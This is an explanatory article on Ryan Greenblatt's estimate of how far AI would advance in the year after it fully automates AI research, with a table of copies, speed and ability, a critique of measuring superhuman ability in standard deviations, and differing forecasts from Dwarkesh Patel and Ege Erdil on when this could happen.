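In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how far AI would advance in the first year after it fully automated AI research. Greenblatt's median guess was a gain of six orders of magnitude in effective compute, or about five years of progress at the earlier pace. Part of each tenfold gain would go into running three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. The rest would raise ability by 1.2 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1 standard deviation per tenfold gain that exam results suggest.

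| | At full automation | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human researchers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability compared with the best human | 0.5 to 1 SD below | about 6 SDs above |

The gain of 7.2 SDs is consistent with how quickly language models have moved through the human range. If they take four to seven years to cover 6.75 SDs, five more years at the same pace would add between 4.8 and 8.4 SDs. What an AI could do with that much extra ability is much less certain.

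In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so Greenblatt's AI would be 11 SDs above it. On a bell curve, one person in 5 × 10^27 would be that able, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. Greenblatt thinks human ability probably reaches its biological limit between 7 and 9 SDs. At 11 SDs, the unit still measures distance from the median but no longer describes how people actually vary.

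The result depends heavily on the method. Under Greenblatt's alternative rule, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves the AI's rank twentyfold. Over six orders of magnitude, its rank improves 64-million-fold, so an AI that started in tenth place would end up as good as the best person on 6.4 million Earths. On a bell curve, that is about 7.4 SDs above the median, or 2.5 SDs above the best real human instead of 6.

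Greenblatt prefers to measure ability above the human range in standard deviations, citing Go, where the best program that could be built today would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths. But Go has clear rules and practice games are easy to generate, while greater skill at scientific research may bring diminishing returns sooner. Greenblatt allows that diminishing returns could begin just beyond the human range, even though the best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than typical ones.

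### How soon?

Informed people still disagree widely about when this will happen. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

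Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

In mathematics, AI went from school exercises to famous open problems in a few years. That is a good guide to AI research only if the hard part is finding ideas rather than testing them. A computer can check a proof quickly, but finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may require a training run that costs millions of dollars. A date near Patel's is plausible if automated researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but if they have to wait for large ones, matching the best human researchers will speed up progress much less.
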